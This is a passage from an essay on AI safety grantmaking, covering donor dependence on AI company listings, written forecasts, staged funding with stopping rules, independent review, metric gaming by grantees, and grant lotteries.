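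Private safety funding depends heavily on the success of the companies whose products it is meant to make safer. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that as much as $40 billion a year of future giving depends on the stock market listings of two AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, reports that one of them, Anthropic, has since gone public, and asks what would happen to the field if the leading companies lost 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted thought the chance of this was at least 10%, while another suggested that safety funding would matter less if it happened. Donors whose wealth depends on AI also have a financial reason, even if they try to ignore it, to doubt that slowing AI down is wise.

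### Decisions that later evidence can correct

A funder can check a forecast about what developers will do, even though it can't check a forecast that a grant will reduce catastrophic risk by 3 basis points. Before approving a grant for a method of detecting deception, for example, the funder could write down a 60% chance that at least two leading developers will use the method before releasing models by the end of 2027, and a 25% chance that they would do so without the grant. The difference is the effect the funder is paying for. The outcome will test only the first forecast, but writing down the second makes it harder to claim later that developers would never have used the method without the grant.

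Over many grants, these forecasts show whether a funder's judgement deserves trust. In 2022, Open Philanthropy reported on more than 700 of its staff's predictions about grants. The predictions were fairly well calibrated, but their average error score was about 0.22, a little better than the 0.25 that someone would get by always answering 50%. A perfect forecaster would score zero. If grantmakers find it this hard to predict what their grantees will do in the next few years, their estimates of effects on catastrophic risk deserve even less confidence.

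Funders can also use written forecasts to set a stopping rule before anyone becomes attached to a project. Suppose a $10 million programme has a 20% chance of success. The funder could pay $2 million first and the other $8 million only if the programme reaches a milestone, which 80% of successful programmes and 20% of unsuccessful ones would reach. The expected cost falls to $4.56 million and the chance of success to 16%, so the expected number of successes per dollar rises by about 75%. However, the rule would stop one in five programmes that would have succeeded. For research that may show nothing for years, the milestone should be something like a convincing experiment rather than adoption by a company.

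A stopping rule should also cover harm. A funder might agree in advance to end a programme if developers mainly use its results to make models more capable, even if the programme meets every other target.

Someone other than the grantmaker should check what happened. In the discussion Trazzi started, Austin Chen of the charity funding platform Manifund said that AI safety is a close-knit field, that public criticism takes a thick skin, and that large funders have little incentive to publish their analyses. A funder could reduce these problems by choosing grants for review at random, with a higher chance for the largest ones, and by paying reviewers the same whatever they conclude. One per cent of a $1 billion budget would pay for 100 reviews at $100,000 each. Outsiders can already choose grants to review from *Trace*, Manifund's public database of AI safety grants.

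If a grantee's future funding depends on any measure, the grantee will be tempted to improve its score instead of its work. A training programme that must place half its graduates in safety jobs can admit people who already have offers. A campaign that must collect 100 signatures from politicians can weaken its statement until they sign it without reading it. A research group that must improve a model's score on a safety test can train the model on similar questions.

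Funders can best protect themselves by having someone other than the grantee do some of the checking. A funder could commission a second safety test that the research group never sees. If the score rises by 30 points on the public test and by 5 on the hidden one, most of the improvement isn't real. For a campaign, a reviewer could interview a random sample of the politicians who signed and ask what they think they agreed to. Grantees should also be able to report failure without automatically losing their funding, because otherwise they will have a strong reason to hide it.

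Funders could also learn more by choosing some grants at random. Sempere notes that few organisations in the field have used randomisation to estimate their own effect. The British Academy already uses a lottery to choose among good applications for small research grants. An AI safety funder could approve the strongest applicants, reject the weakest, and hold a lottery for those it can't separate. If 40 applicants a year entered the lottery and half of them won, after five years the funder could compare 100 winners with 100 similar applicants who lost. The comparison would show whether grants lead people to do more safety research.
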